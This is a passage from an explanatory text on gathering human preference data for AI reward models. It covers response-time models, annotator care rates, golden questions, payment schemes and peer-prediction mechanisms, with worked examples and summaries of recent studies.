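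The risk is greater when the system is meant to make people think. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, asked people to judge whether a simulated farm worker was behaving respectfully. A language model guessed each person's rule, for example that the worker should stay in its own orchard, and suggested other considerations, such as whether it picked up rubbish. People could then revise their judgements. The system then asked about the cases where its predictions were least certain. In two small studies, with 21 participants judging respect and 9 judging the ethics of self-driving cars, it predicted people's judgements significantly better than simpler systems. It isn't clear how many participants already cared about considerations such as rubbish before the system suggested them.

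### When to ask and when to infer

An interviewer doesn't need to ask about every preference, because preferences tend to be correlated. A tourist who likes one museum will probably like another. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, model how many questions an AI assistant should ask before it infers the remaining preferences.

Each user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups. Members of one group start with "no" on everything and members of the other with "yes", and then each preference flips independently with probability $p$. The assistant knows these proportions but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about $k$ preferences and guesses the others. If it gets $B$ of them wrong, the user's benefit is

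$$U = n - k - B$$

so answering a question costs as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose a person has ten preferences and belongs to one of two equally sized groups, and each preference has a 10 per cent chance of differing from the group's. If the assistant asks nothing, it gets half the preferences wrong, for a benefit of 5. One question identifies the group 90 per cent of the time and reduces the error rate on the other nine preferences to 18 per cent, which raises the benefit to 7.4. Further questions would lower the benefit.

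Now suppose that 90 per cent of users belong to one group. The assistant does best on average by asking nothing and treating everyone as a member of the majority:

| | Average benefit, majority | Average benefit, minority | Average benefit, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Two questions | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Most inference errors affect the minority. Two questions would largely fix this, but nine users would each lose 1.9 to help one gain 5. Whether that is worth it depends on how much one cares about inequality, so Park and colleagues add a parameter, $\gamma$, that gives more weight to the worst-off users as it rises. In their model, raising $\gamma$ can first increase the best number of questions and then reduce it, because questions burden the worst-off users too. The assistant also starts to choose compromises, such as an itinerary that mixes museums and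 cafes.

They also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked. With a cost of 0.3 per question, four questions gave the highest average benefit. The best number of questions was nine at $\gamma = 5$ and all ten at $\gamma = 10$. The researchers assumed the cost, and their theoretical model also assumes that the assistant knows exactly how preferences are distributed, which no real assistant does.

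A developer faces much the same choice when it uses an AI judge or a reward model to fill in labels that people never gave. If most annotators like short answers, guessing that everyone does will look accurate on average, even if the guess is nearly always wrong for people with poor eyesight who use a screen reader and want every step spelled out. The developer should therefore also measure accuracy separately for people with unusual preferences.

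### Why strong preferences bring fast answers

An annotator choosing between a clear explanation and gibberish answers at once, but she hesitates when both explanations are good. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence for one option or the other accumulates in her mind, with random ups and downs, until it reaches a boundary and she decides. The stronger her preference, the more steadily the evidence drifts towards one side.

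Let $\mu$ be the difference in value between options A and B, and let the boundaries be at $a$ and $-a$. With noise of unit size,

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2a\mu}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{a \tanh(a\mu)}{\mu}$$

where $T$ is the decision time and its average is $a^2$ when $\mu = 0$. The first formula is Bradley-Terry with a score gap of $2a\mu$. So the model agrees with the usual one about choices, and adds a prediction about time. A higher boundary describes a more cautious person, who is slower but more likely to choose the option she values more.

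With a boundary of 1, a comparison that splits 50 to 50 takes 1 unit of time on average. For one that splits 90 to 10, $\mu$ is 1.10 and the average time is $0.8/1.10$, or 0.73. The table uses the $p(1-p)$ measure of information from the choice of comparisons.

| Split of choices | Average decision time | Information per label | Information per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
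| 75–25 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 90–10 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 99–1 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A toss-up provides 2.8 times as much information per label as the 90–10 comparison, but only about 2.0 times as much per minute. A developer who pays by the hour should therefore favour close comparisons somewhat less than the per-label figure suggests. However, the per-minute figure excludes the time spent reading the outputs. If reading adds 5 units of time to every label, the toss-up provides 2.7 times as much information per minute.

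Response times are most useful when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose 99 per cent of annotators prefer A in one pair and 99.9 per cent prefer A in another. With 100 labels on each, the developer would expect one dissenting label for the first pair and probably none for the second, which hardly distinguishes them. But the model predicts average times of 0.43 and 0.29, and 100 responses are enough to measure each to within about 0.03. A single response time is much less informative, because toss-ups take 1 unit on average with a standard deviation of 0.8, so many are answered quickly.

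### Learning from choices and times together

When the boundary is 1, the two formulas together imply that $\mu$ equals the average choice divided by the average time, where a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1. For the 90–10 comparison, that is 0.8 divided by 0.73, or 1.10, as expected.

The difficulty is that a developer usually has one label per pair and therefore has to estimate the average time from similar pairs. If the estimate is 10 per cent too low, the rule gives 1.22 instead of 1.10, an error of 11 per cent. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, propose a loss that corrects for this. With $Y$ as the choice, $T$ as the recorded time, $t$ as the estimated average time and $\tilde{\mu}$ as a rough first guess at the preference, it is

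$$\left(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde{\mu} - \mu t\right)^2$$

The middle term, which depends on the gap between recorded and estimated times, cancels most of the error. In the same example, a rough guess of 1.0 gives a result of 1.11, which is 1 per cent too high. Small errors in $t$ and $\tilde{\mu}$ affect the result only through their product or their squares, a property called Neyman orthogonality.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error when learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because strong preferences produce nearly unanimous labels. Adding response times makes the error grow only polynomially. In one experiment with 2,000 pairs, they varied the boundary and measured the squared error in the learned rewards. At a boundary of 0.5, the error was 13.1 with choices alone, 10.3 with the uncorrected rule and 9.3 with the corrected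 loss. At 2.5, the errors were 20.2, 13.2 and 10.1, respectively.

The correction made much less difference when the learned rewards were used to pick the better option. At a boundary of 0.5, the total loss from bad picks was 0.298 with choices alone and 0.254 with either method that used response times. So the correction mainly improved the estimates of how much better one option was. The drift-diffusion model generated all the choices and times, even in a test on real pairs of images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, where a trained model supplied the preferences. The results therefore show what the method can do if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

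*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less. It ranks each annotator's answers from fastest to slowest. Training then encourages the reward model to predict the option the annotator chose, and to predict a larger reward gap when the answer was faster. The method never compares times between annotators, so it doesn't matter if one is twice as fast as another. With only one answer to rank, the method is the same as Bradley-Terry.

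With simulated times, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry using 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Shuffling the times removed much of the benefit, which suggests that the method was learning from them. The team then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of language-model responses labelled by 227 crowdworkers. Response time was not a useful signal there, even though the team compared times only within the same annotator and between texts of similar length. The crowdworkers had also reported the strength of their preferences, judged several qualities separately and given reasons, and the recorded time probably included some of that work.

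Other signs of preference strength did better on the same data. Ranking comparisons by how many of four annotators agreed raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 3.0 percentage points, but it requires four labels per comparison. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

### Recovering an average preference from anonymous people

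Response times could also help when annotators disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A by 1 and 40 per cent prefer B by 2. With a boundary of 1, A gets 54 per cent of the choices, so a reward model trained on choices alone scores A higher. But the average preference is 0.2 in favour of B, because the people who prefer B care more. They also decide faster, taking 0.48 units of time on average, compared with 0.76 for the people who prefer A.

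Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times are enough to recover the average preference, even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once. They multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its response time. With a boundary of 1, the weight is 3 for an answer after 0.25 units of time, about 1 after 0.5 units and 0.16 after 1 unit. If the boundary is unknown, they estimate it from the same response times, mainly the fastest ones.

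They tested this on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They wanted to estimate how much people on average cared about the extra money and about the delay. Only the ratio between the two could be compared, so they measured how closely the estimate matched the average of the participants' individual estimates in direction, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was about 0.998 with response times (an error of about 4 degrees) and 0.993 to 0.994 with choices alone (about 6 to 7 degrees). Response times improved the estimate, but choices alone were already close.

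The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If two people both prefer A by 1, but one has a boundary of 1 and the other, more cautious, has a boundary of 2, the second takes 2.5 times as long. A developer who didn't know which person had which boundary would conclude that the cautious one cares less. ResponseRank avoids this by comparing each annotator only with herself, but this requires knowing which answers are hers, and it doesn't show whether she cares more than someone else.

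### When speed misleads

A choice between two sums of money takes little reading, whereas an annotator may spend minutes reading two long answers before preferring one. Sawarni and colleagues show that a small error in the assumed reading time does little harm, but for text the error could easily be larger than the decision time. If reading takes 120 seconds, give or take 20, a 3-second difference in decision time is very hard to detect. Subtracting an estimate based on length helps only if people read at a steady pace, but they slow down for drug names, search for sources and go back to check a sentence.

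Distraction adds long times that have nothing to do with the question. If an annotator answers the door halfway through a comparison, her strong preference looks weak. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times to limit their influence. ResponseRank uses only the order of the times, so an hour's break has the same effect as any other time that ranks last. Careless clicks are a bigger problem for the weighting that Echenique and colleagues use. With a boundary of 1, an answer after 0.1 units of time gets a weight of 9, more than 50 times the weight of an answer after a full unit, so a few people who click without reading could have a large influence on the result.

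Annotators who are trying can also choose the wrong answer when they respond quickly. Both methods of weighting across annotators would count a hurried vote for the warm answer about ibuprofen as a stronger preference than a careful vote for the answer with the warning, even though the developer paid for careful reading.

None of the three studies tests how well response times would work once annotators learned that the developer was using them. An annotator who worries about looking careless could wait before clicking, and one who wants her opinion to count for more could click at once. Either would break the link between response time and strength of preference that the methods rely on.

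Recording response times is still worthwhile, because a developer can check whether they reflect strength of preference before using them. It could log when the outputs appeared, when the annotator last scrolled and when she answered, and pause the clock if she switched to another window. It could then check the times against the questions it had already planned to repeat. The repeats should swap the order of the outputs, because otherwise someone who always clicks on the left would also be fast and consistent. Suppose the developer has 500 repeats and, among outputs of similar length, divides each annotator's first answers into a faster and a slower half. If people repeat 90 per cent of their fast answers and 75 per cent of their slow ones, speed probably reflects strength of preference. If the two halves are equally stable, the developer should train on the choices alone.

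## Monitoring and paying annotators without an answer key

An annotator who spends ten minutes comparing two answers about ibuprofen puts in the effort, but the developer gets most of the benefit. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Developers would usually address it by inspecting the work and paying for quality, but without an answer key, an honest minority view can look like carelessness. The developer can't judge her by the finished model either, because training pools her labels with thousands of others.

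### A care rate for each annotator

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that every label is either considered or a coin flip. An annotator's care rate, $\eta$, is the probability that she considers any given comparison. If a share $p$ of people would prefer output A after considering it, then

$$P(\text{she picks A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

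When 80 per cent of people prefer A, an annotator with a care rate of 0.9 picks it 77 per cent of the time, and one with a care rate of 0.6 picks it 68 per cent of the time. If all the mismatches in the health example were random, the match rates of 65 per cent for quick labels and 85 per cent for careful ones would mean care rates of 0.3 and 0.7.

The model assumes that mistakes are random, so it doesn't cover hurried annotators who are swayed by a reassuring tone. It also assumes that an annotator is equally likely to be careful on every comparison, although she might well read the short ones and guess on the long ones.

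A developer can check her labels against an expert's, against her own earlier answers, or against questions whose answers are almost certain. In this model, the chance that a label passes any of these checks is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how much one check reveals about care. A guesser passes half the time whatever $c$ is. The table shows roughly how many checks it takes to separate care rates of 0.9 and 0.6, if the developer accepts a 5 per cent chance of misjudging either annotator.

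| $c$ | Pass rate at $\eta = 0.9$ | Pass rate at $\eta = 0.6$ | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 50 |
| 0.8 | 86% | 74% | 120 |
| 0.5 | 72.5% | 65% | 410 |
| 0.25 | 61% | 57.5% | 1,850 |

### Agreement with an expert

The developer can have an expert label a random sample of the annotator's comparisons and count how many labels match. This assumes that the annotator and the expert would usually agree if both were careful. If the annotator would pick A with probability $p$ after considering a pair, and the expert would pick it with probability $p_e$, then $c$ is the average of $4(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2})$ over the sample.

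When both would choose the same output 95 per cent of the time, $c$ is 0.81 and the developer needs about 110 checks. When both would choose it only 75 per cent of the time, $c$ is 0.25 and the developer needs 1,850. Checks therefore give the least evidence of an annotator's effort on close comparisons, which can be the most useful for training a reward model.

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels even an ideal test would need on four preference datasets if it used the exact probability that people would prefer each output. It needed 100 to 500 labels to reduce its errors to a reasonable level on three of the datasets, and far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert might have to redo a few hundred of them each week. A developer that can afford this could instead hire the expert to do the labelling, but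 would then need a way to check the expert. The label counts depend on estimated preference probabilities, which came from AI scores for three of the datasets.

An expert check penalises careful people with minority views the most. Suppose that, after thinking about it, an annotator chooses the reassuring answer 90 per cent of the time, and the expert chooses it 10 per cent of the time. They agree on 18 per cent of such pairs, whereas someone guessing at random agrees with the expert on 50 per cent. On these questions $c$ is negative, so the annotator's score falls as she works more carefully.

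### Agreement with oneself

The repeated questions that test whether a question has a stable answer can also test the person answering. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose this as a better check for preference labels, because the developer compares each annotator only with herself. The chance that her two labels match is

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1 - \delta)}{2}$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful people who change their minds. An annotator who always considers the question matches her earlier answer with probability $1 - \delta/2$. This is the general formula with $c = 1 - \delta$.

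If careful people never change their minds, annotators with care rates of 0.9 and 0.6 give the same answer to a repeated question 95 and 80 per cent of the time. With 50 repeated questions and a pass mark of 45 matches, the first annotator fails about 4 per cent of the time and the second passes about 5 per cent of the time. If careful people repeat only 90 per cent of their choices, $\delta$ is 0.2 and the developer needs about 120 repeated questions to keep the error rates about this low.

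Fifty repeats per annotator are affordable on a large job. If ten annotators share the 6,000 careful labels in the health example, each does 600, and the repeats cost another $250 per annotator. But at a repetition rate of 5 per cent, an annotator would have to answer 1,000 questions before the developer could judge her.

This check disadvantages people with mild preferences. Someone who leans towards A and picks it 75 per cent of the time repeats her choice only 62.5 per cent of the time, however carefully she reads. $\delta$ is then 0.75, so the check is as uninformative as the expert's check was on the same kind of pair. Repeating only questions on which people tend to have clear views reduces the problem.

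Liu, Wang and colleagues find that self-consistency generally beats the expert check, especially on the dataset with the most close comparisons. But they simulated the repeated labels. Their main comparison of payment schemes sets $\delta$ at 0.02, so a careful annotator gives the same answer again 99 per cent of the time. They also tried values up to 0.2. Real annotators may be less consistent than that.

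The formula also assumes that an annotator who sees a question twice is careful both times or neither time. If she decides independently each time whether to be careful, she is careful both times with probability $\eta^2$. With $\delta$ at zero, a care rate of 0.9 then produces 90.5 per cent agreement instead of 95, and a developer using the original formula would estimate her care rate at 0.81.

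A worse problem is that annotators can be consistent without reading the answers. An annotator who always chooses the longer answer will match herself every time, so the formula gives her a care rate of 1. Swapping the order of the outputs catches someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who chooses by length. Checking her choices against an expert's would at least lower her score when the expert preferred the shorter answer.

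### Golden questions

A golden question is one that the developer hides among ordinary questions and already knows the answer to. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two criteria for choosing them. The answer should be nearly certain, so that a wrong answer is evidence of carelessness rather than different taste. The question should also look like the others, because an annotator who can recognise golden questions could answer only those carefully.

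Their method uses a trained reward model to pick the comparisons where it is most confident, and people can then remove any that look doubtful. On most of six datasets, the reward model agreed with more than 90 per cent of the recorded labels in the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. They recommend using a few dozen to a hundred golden questions, and the care-rate model gives similar numbers. If careful annotators always agree with the answers, $c$ is 1 and 50 questions are enough to distinguish a care rate of 0.9 from one of 0.6. If they agree with only 90 per cent of the answers, $c$ falls to 0.8 and the developer needs 120.

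The team tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like all the others, while for the other 45, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular response.

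| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven, people who passed | Accuracy on the other seven, people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking golden questions are better at identifying good annotators. That makes sense, but with 45 people in each group, a difference of 4 points between the gaps could easily be chance. Everyone was offered the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Two questions are too few to judge an individual, since someone who only guesses passes both 25 per cent of the time and someone with a care rate of 0.6 passes both 64 per cent of the time.

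The two selection criteria also conflict. The pairs a reward model is surest about probably include many where one answer is plainly terrible. An annotator could therefore answer the obvious pairs correctly and guess on the rest. Even if she doesn't do this on purpose, she can pass easy questions with a glance, so passing them doesn't show that she would spend ten minutes on a hard one.

The developer may also penalise an annotator who is right when the reward model strongly favours the wrong answer. If the model rates the warm ibuprofen answer as almost certainly better, an annotator who looks up the drug interaction and chooses the answer that warns about it will fail the golden question. For health advice, it would be safer to build some golden questions from comparisons that pharmacists have discussed and settled. These cost more to make, but they can be difficult without being matters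 of taste.

### A bonus for passing or pay that rises with the score

Suppose an annotator values the effort of labelling a batch at $200\eta^2$ dollars, where $\eta$ is her care rate. That is $162 at a care rate of 0.9 and $200 at full care. She could earn the equivalent of $600 elsewhere. If the developer could observe her care rate and wanted 0.9, it would pay her $762 for working at that rate and nothing otherwise.

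In practice, it sees only the results of, say, 50 checks with $c = 1$. It could pay a base amount plus a bonus if she passes at least 45 of them. It could instead use linear pay, which rises steadily with the share of checks she passes. Both schemes in the table pay an annotator with a care rate of 0.9 an average of $762, and both make 0.9 her best choice if she cares only about average pay.

| | Threshold bonus | Linear pay |
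|---|---|---|
| Payment | $540, plus $231 for 45 passes or more | $78, plus $720 times the share passed |
| Value to her after effort, at $\eta = 0.9$ | $600 | $600 |
| At $\eta = 0.6$ | $479 | $582 |
| If she guesses everything | $540 | $438 |
| Typical variation in pay at $\eta = 0.9$ | $44 | $22 |

Luck affects the annotator's earnings half as much under linear pay as under the bonus. But cutting her care rate from 0.9 to 0.6 costs her only $18 under linear pay, compared with $121 under the bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues make the same general point, that linear pay gives a developer less control over how much effort annotators choose. Under the bonus, however, an annotator who can't reach the pass mark is better off guessing every answer than working at a care rate of 0.6, because moderate effort is tiring and almost never earns the bonus.

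Liu, Wang and colleagues compare the two schemes when annotators dislike risk and the developer has many checks. An annotator who dislikes risk wants extra pay to accept an uncertain income, so noisy checks cost the developer money even when they are right on average. The loss is how much worse off the developer is than if it could observe quality perfectly. As the number of checks, $n$, grows, the loss shrinks in proportion to

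$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}} \;\text{ for a threshold bonus}, \qquad \frac{1}{I\,n} \;\text{ for linear pay}$$

Here $I$ is the Fisher information about the care rate in a single check. If $\eta^*$ is the care rate the developer would choose with perfect observation,

$$I = \frac{c^2}{1 - c^2(\eta^*)^2}$$

At $\eta^* = 0.9$, $I$ is 5.3 when $c$ is 1 and 0.31 when $c$ is 0.5, so a developer using the weaker check needs about 17 times as many checks to get the same result from linear pay. Going from 50 checks to 200 cuts the loss under linear pay to a quarter of its original size, but cuts the loss under a threshold bonus only to about 43 per cent. Provably, no other payment rule can shrink the loss at a faster rate than linear pay.

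Under linear pay, good and bad luck on individual checks average out, and the variance of the annotator's income falls in proportion to $1/n$. Adding checks doesn't remove her risk under a pass mark, because once she is almost certain to pass, she can take less care. If 100 checks make her nearly sure of the bonus at a care rate of 0.9, she will relax until any further drop would put the bonus at real risk. To keep her at 0.9, the developer has to raise the pass mark as it adds checks, which means she always has some chance of losing the whole bonus through bad luck.

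The result reverses if effort comes in only a few levels. Suppose the annotator can choose only between care rates of 0.9 and 0.6. A pass mark of 90 out of 100 then fails her only about 1 per cent of the time if she is careful, and she can't exploit that margin by relaxing slightly. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Frick and colleagues that in such cases the loss from a threshold bonus shrinks exponentially with the number of checks, and that no contract does better. A pass mark may therefore suit a job where the main choice is whether to open the reference page at all, while linear pay suits one where people can vary how closely they read.

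An annotator who doesn't mind risk cares only about her average pay, so linear pay based on a single check can achieve the same result as perfect observation. But few people would accept the payments this requires, especially when the check is weak. If $c$ is 0.5 in the example, the payment for a perfect score has to double to $1,440, and the base pay becomes −$282. With 50 checks, her pay would also typically vary by $91. A developer that can't set a negative base has to pay more on average or settle for less care, so improving the check first may be cheaper.

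### Judging users who work for free

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. The user knows what she wanted from her question, so she may be a better judge than a hired annotator. But she has no reason to choose carefully, and the company can't put golden questions into her conversations or make her compare the same pair twice.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest producing the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's responses more often, while users who click at random should choose each model equally often. If a share $\mu$ of considered choices favour the stronger model, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$. This formula applies the care-rate model to a user's whole history instead of a single pair.

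The history alone isn't enough to estimate both $\eta$ and $\mu$. A user who picks the stronger model 60 per cent of the time could be fully attentive when the models are close ($\mu = 0.6$), or barely attentive when one is always better ($\mu = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$). Cai and Li recommend having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate $\mu$. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation then estimates attentiveness ($\eta$). It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, uses each person's choices to estimate how attentive she is, updates the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

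For example, suppose 80 per cent of users have an attentiveness of 0.98, the rest have 0.2, and $\mu$ is 0.74. Someone who picks the stronger model in 37 of 50 comparisons is almost certainly attentive. If they pick it in only 30, the probability that they are attentive falls to 38 per cent.

To test whether this improves training, Cai and Li simulated 400 users who made 50 choices each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the inattentive ones were random. They then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, either on all the labels or on those from the 80 per cent of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting version.

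| Source of prompts | Simulated users | All labels | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80% attentive, 20% casual | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness varies smoothly | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | 80% attentive, 20% casual | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness varies smoothly | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped even though it removed a fifth of the data. The best cut-off was stricter when more of the users were casual.

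The effect of filtering also depended on the gap between the two models. With $\mu$ at 0.98 or 0.74, filtering raised the win rate to 64 per cent, against 67 per cent when it used the users' true attentiveness. When both responses came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59 per cent, because attentive and casual users chose each side equally often. A very large gap makes inattentive users easy to spot, but Cai and Li warn that a model may learn less from comparisons where the rejected response is very poor.

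Each simulated user either answered at random or was attentive in the same way as the other attentive users. A real user might consistently prefer the weaker model because its answers are shorter, and the filter would treat her as careless. Someone who asks only simple questions that both models answer equally well would also look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when $\mu$ varies. Grouping by topic would help the user with simple questions, but it would help the one who likes short answers only if the developer recognised that her group had a different $\mu$, which would require labels from people who share her taste.

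### Signs that annotators are gaming the checks

Once pay depends on a check, annotators have a reason to learn what it measures. Liu, Cai and colleagues warn that a small set of golden questions is vulnerable to attack. Annotators who compare notes can soon work out which questions keep appearing. If they pass 98 per cent of the old golden questions but only 80 per cent of new ones, the old answers have probably leaked. An annotator who spends 90 seconds on golden questions and 15 seconds on ordinary ones of the same length has probably learned to tell them apart.

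Very high self-consistency is suspicious if it extends to near-ties, where careful people often change their minds. The developer can then test how well a simple rule predicts the annotator's labels. If an annotator picks the longer answer 97 per cent of the time and her colleagues pick it 60 per cent of the time, she may be following a rule, though she may just like detail. Golden questions can show which, if the shorter answer is clearly better in half of them. An annotator who reads the answers will pass nearly all the golden questions, while one who goes by length will pass only half, the same as a guesser.

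When annotators earn a bonus for reaching a pass mark, many can end up scoring just above it and few just below. This may mean they know which questions count and stop trying once they have passed enough of them. The developer could look for a drop in quality late in each batch, and spread the checks unpredictably through the work.

As annotators' scores on the checks rise, their labels should also improve. To test this, the developer could compare reward models trained on labels from before and after the scheme began, using the same kind of held-out test as for active selection. If the later model does no better, the developer is paying annotators to pass checks without getting better labels.

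## Paying annotators according to what others report

Expert labels and golden questions both require someone to settle the right answer first. Other annotators' labels are easier to get, because the developer often has several people judge the same pair anyway. The developer could pay an annotator more when her labels match theirs, but the obvious way of doing this rewards people for hiding unusual preferences.

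### Why simple agreement rewards guessing the majority

The most basic rule is output agreement. *Peer Neighborhood Mechanisms* (2023) explains that it pays people a constant reward when their reports are identical. As an invented example, suppose two annotators each earn $1 if they choose the same ibuprofen answer, and everyone initially expects 75 per cent of annotators to prefer the warm answer. An annotator's own preference is evidence about other people's, so someone who prefers the warm answer raises her estimate to 80 per cent, and someone who prefers the answer with the warning lowers hers to 60 per cent.

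The annotator who prefers the warning can then expect 40 cents for saying so and 60 cents for choosing the warm answer. Output agreement pays annotators more for honesty only if each believes her own view is the most common one. That is a fair assumption about people reading house numbers off photographs, but it fails for anyone who knows her taste is unusual.

Paying annotators for agreement also rewards them for not reading. If each match pays $1, careful annotators who agree 80 per cent of the time earn 80 cents per label on average. If they all choose the answer on the left instead, and see the answers in the same order, they earn $1 per label.

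### Turning a label into a forecast

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction as a solution to the first problem. The developer treats each label as a forecast of what a colleague will say, and pays the annotator according to the forecast's accuracy. In the ibuprofen example, choosing the warm answer counts as forecasting an 80 per cent chance that the colleague will choose it too, and choosing the one with the warning counts as forecasting 60 per cent.

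The payment uses a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster her highest average score when she states what she really believes. One such rule is

$$\text{score} = 1 - (y - f)^2$$

where $f$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the colleague chooses the warm answer and 0 if not. The average scores are then:

| She prefers | Score if she says so | Score if she chooses the other answer |
|---|---|---|
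| The warm answer | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| The answer with the warning | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The annotator who prefers the warning now does best by choosing it, even though she expects most colleagues to disagree, because 60 per cent is her honest forecast.

Annotators also earn more by reading, since forming their own preference helps them forecast what others will report. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) illustrates this with coin tosses. A person who doesn't toss her own coin can only give even odds on what someone else saw. But the reward for reading can be tiny. In the ibuprofen example, annotators who read score 0.82 on average, and one who always chooses the warm answer without reading scores 0.81. If careful reading takes time worth $5 to an annotator, the developer would have to pay $500 per point to make it worthwhile, and her colleague's choice could then change her pay for one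 label by $300.

The developer would also need to know the figures of 80 and 60 per cent before collecting any labels. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, note that Miller's method requires full knowledge of the beliefs that annotators share at the start. A developer that knew this much about how preferences are distributed would have less need to buy labels.

### The Bayesian truth serum

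Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets the missing information from the annotators. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. If she chooses answer $k$, her score is

$$\log\frac{x_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j x_j \log\frac{y_j}{x_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the share of people who chose answer $j$, $y_j$ is the share she predicted, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer $k$. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and the positive constant $\alpha$ sets its weight.

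An unpopular answer can therefore earn more than a popular one. Suppose again that people who prefer the warm answer predict an 80–20 split and people who prefer the warning predict 60–40. The table gives the first term of the score for two possible results.

| Share who choose the warm answer | Score for choosing it | Score for choosing the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| 60% | −0.17 | 0.42 |

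Annotators who prefer the warm answer expect results like the first row, and those who prefer the warning expect results like the second. In each case, choosing the answer they prefer scores better. Each annotator thinks other people underestimate how common her view is, so she expects to gain by reporting it. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium under assumptions that include a very large group and shared initial beliefs.

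More recent work suggests that a large group can partly make up for differences in initial beliefs, a possibility *Carrot and Stick* doesn't address. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to evaluating language models, proves that honest reporting is approximately optimal in its own mechanism when there are enough participants and their beliefs come from the same distribution. In a large pool, participants gain little by tailoring a lie to particular people.

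The truth serum has two drawbacks for annotation. Annotators must make a prediction with every label, and they get no reward for honesty when everyone already knows how opinion divides. If all annotators know that exactly 20 per cent of people prefer short answers, and predict 20 per cent, the first term is $\log(0.2/0.2)$, which is zero. The term is also zero for the other label, so an annotator earns the same whichever label she gives.

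### Agreement beyond chance

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a rule in 2013 that needs only the labels. It starts with agreement on a comparison that two annotators share and subtracts agreement between their labels on different comparisons:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[\text{same label, shared comparison}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{same label, different comparisons}]$$

Each bracket counts 1 if the labels match and 0 if not. If the developer calls the outputs "1" and "2" at random, two annotators who answer different questions will match half the time. A higher match rate on the shared comparison suggests that the annotators responded to its content.

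Suppose, for illustration, that other annotators read carefully, that a careful annotator with typical tastes agrees with them 80 per cent of the time, and that they would agree by chance 50 per cent of the time.

| What she does | Agreement on the shared comparison | Agreement across different comparisons | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and shares the majority's taste | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
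| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always chooses output 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reads carefully, has the opposite taste and says so | 20% | 50% | −0.3 |
| Has the opposite taste and reports the majority's | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |

If everyone always chooses output 1, both rates are 100 per cent and the score is still zero, which is the main improvement over output agreement. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that with two possible answers, honest reporting is the equilibrium that pays best. It also extends the idea to questions with more than two answers, where no equilibrium pays more than the honest one and answering without looking at the question always pays less.

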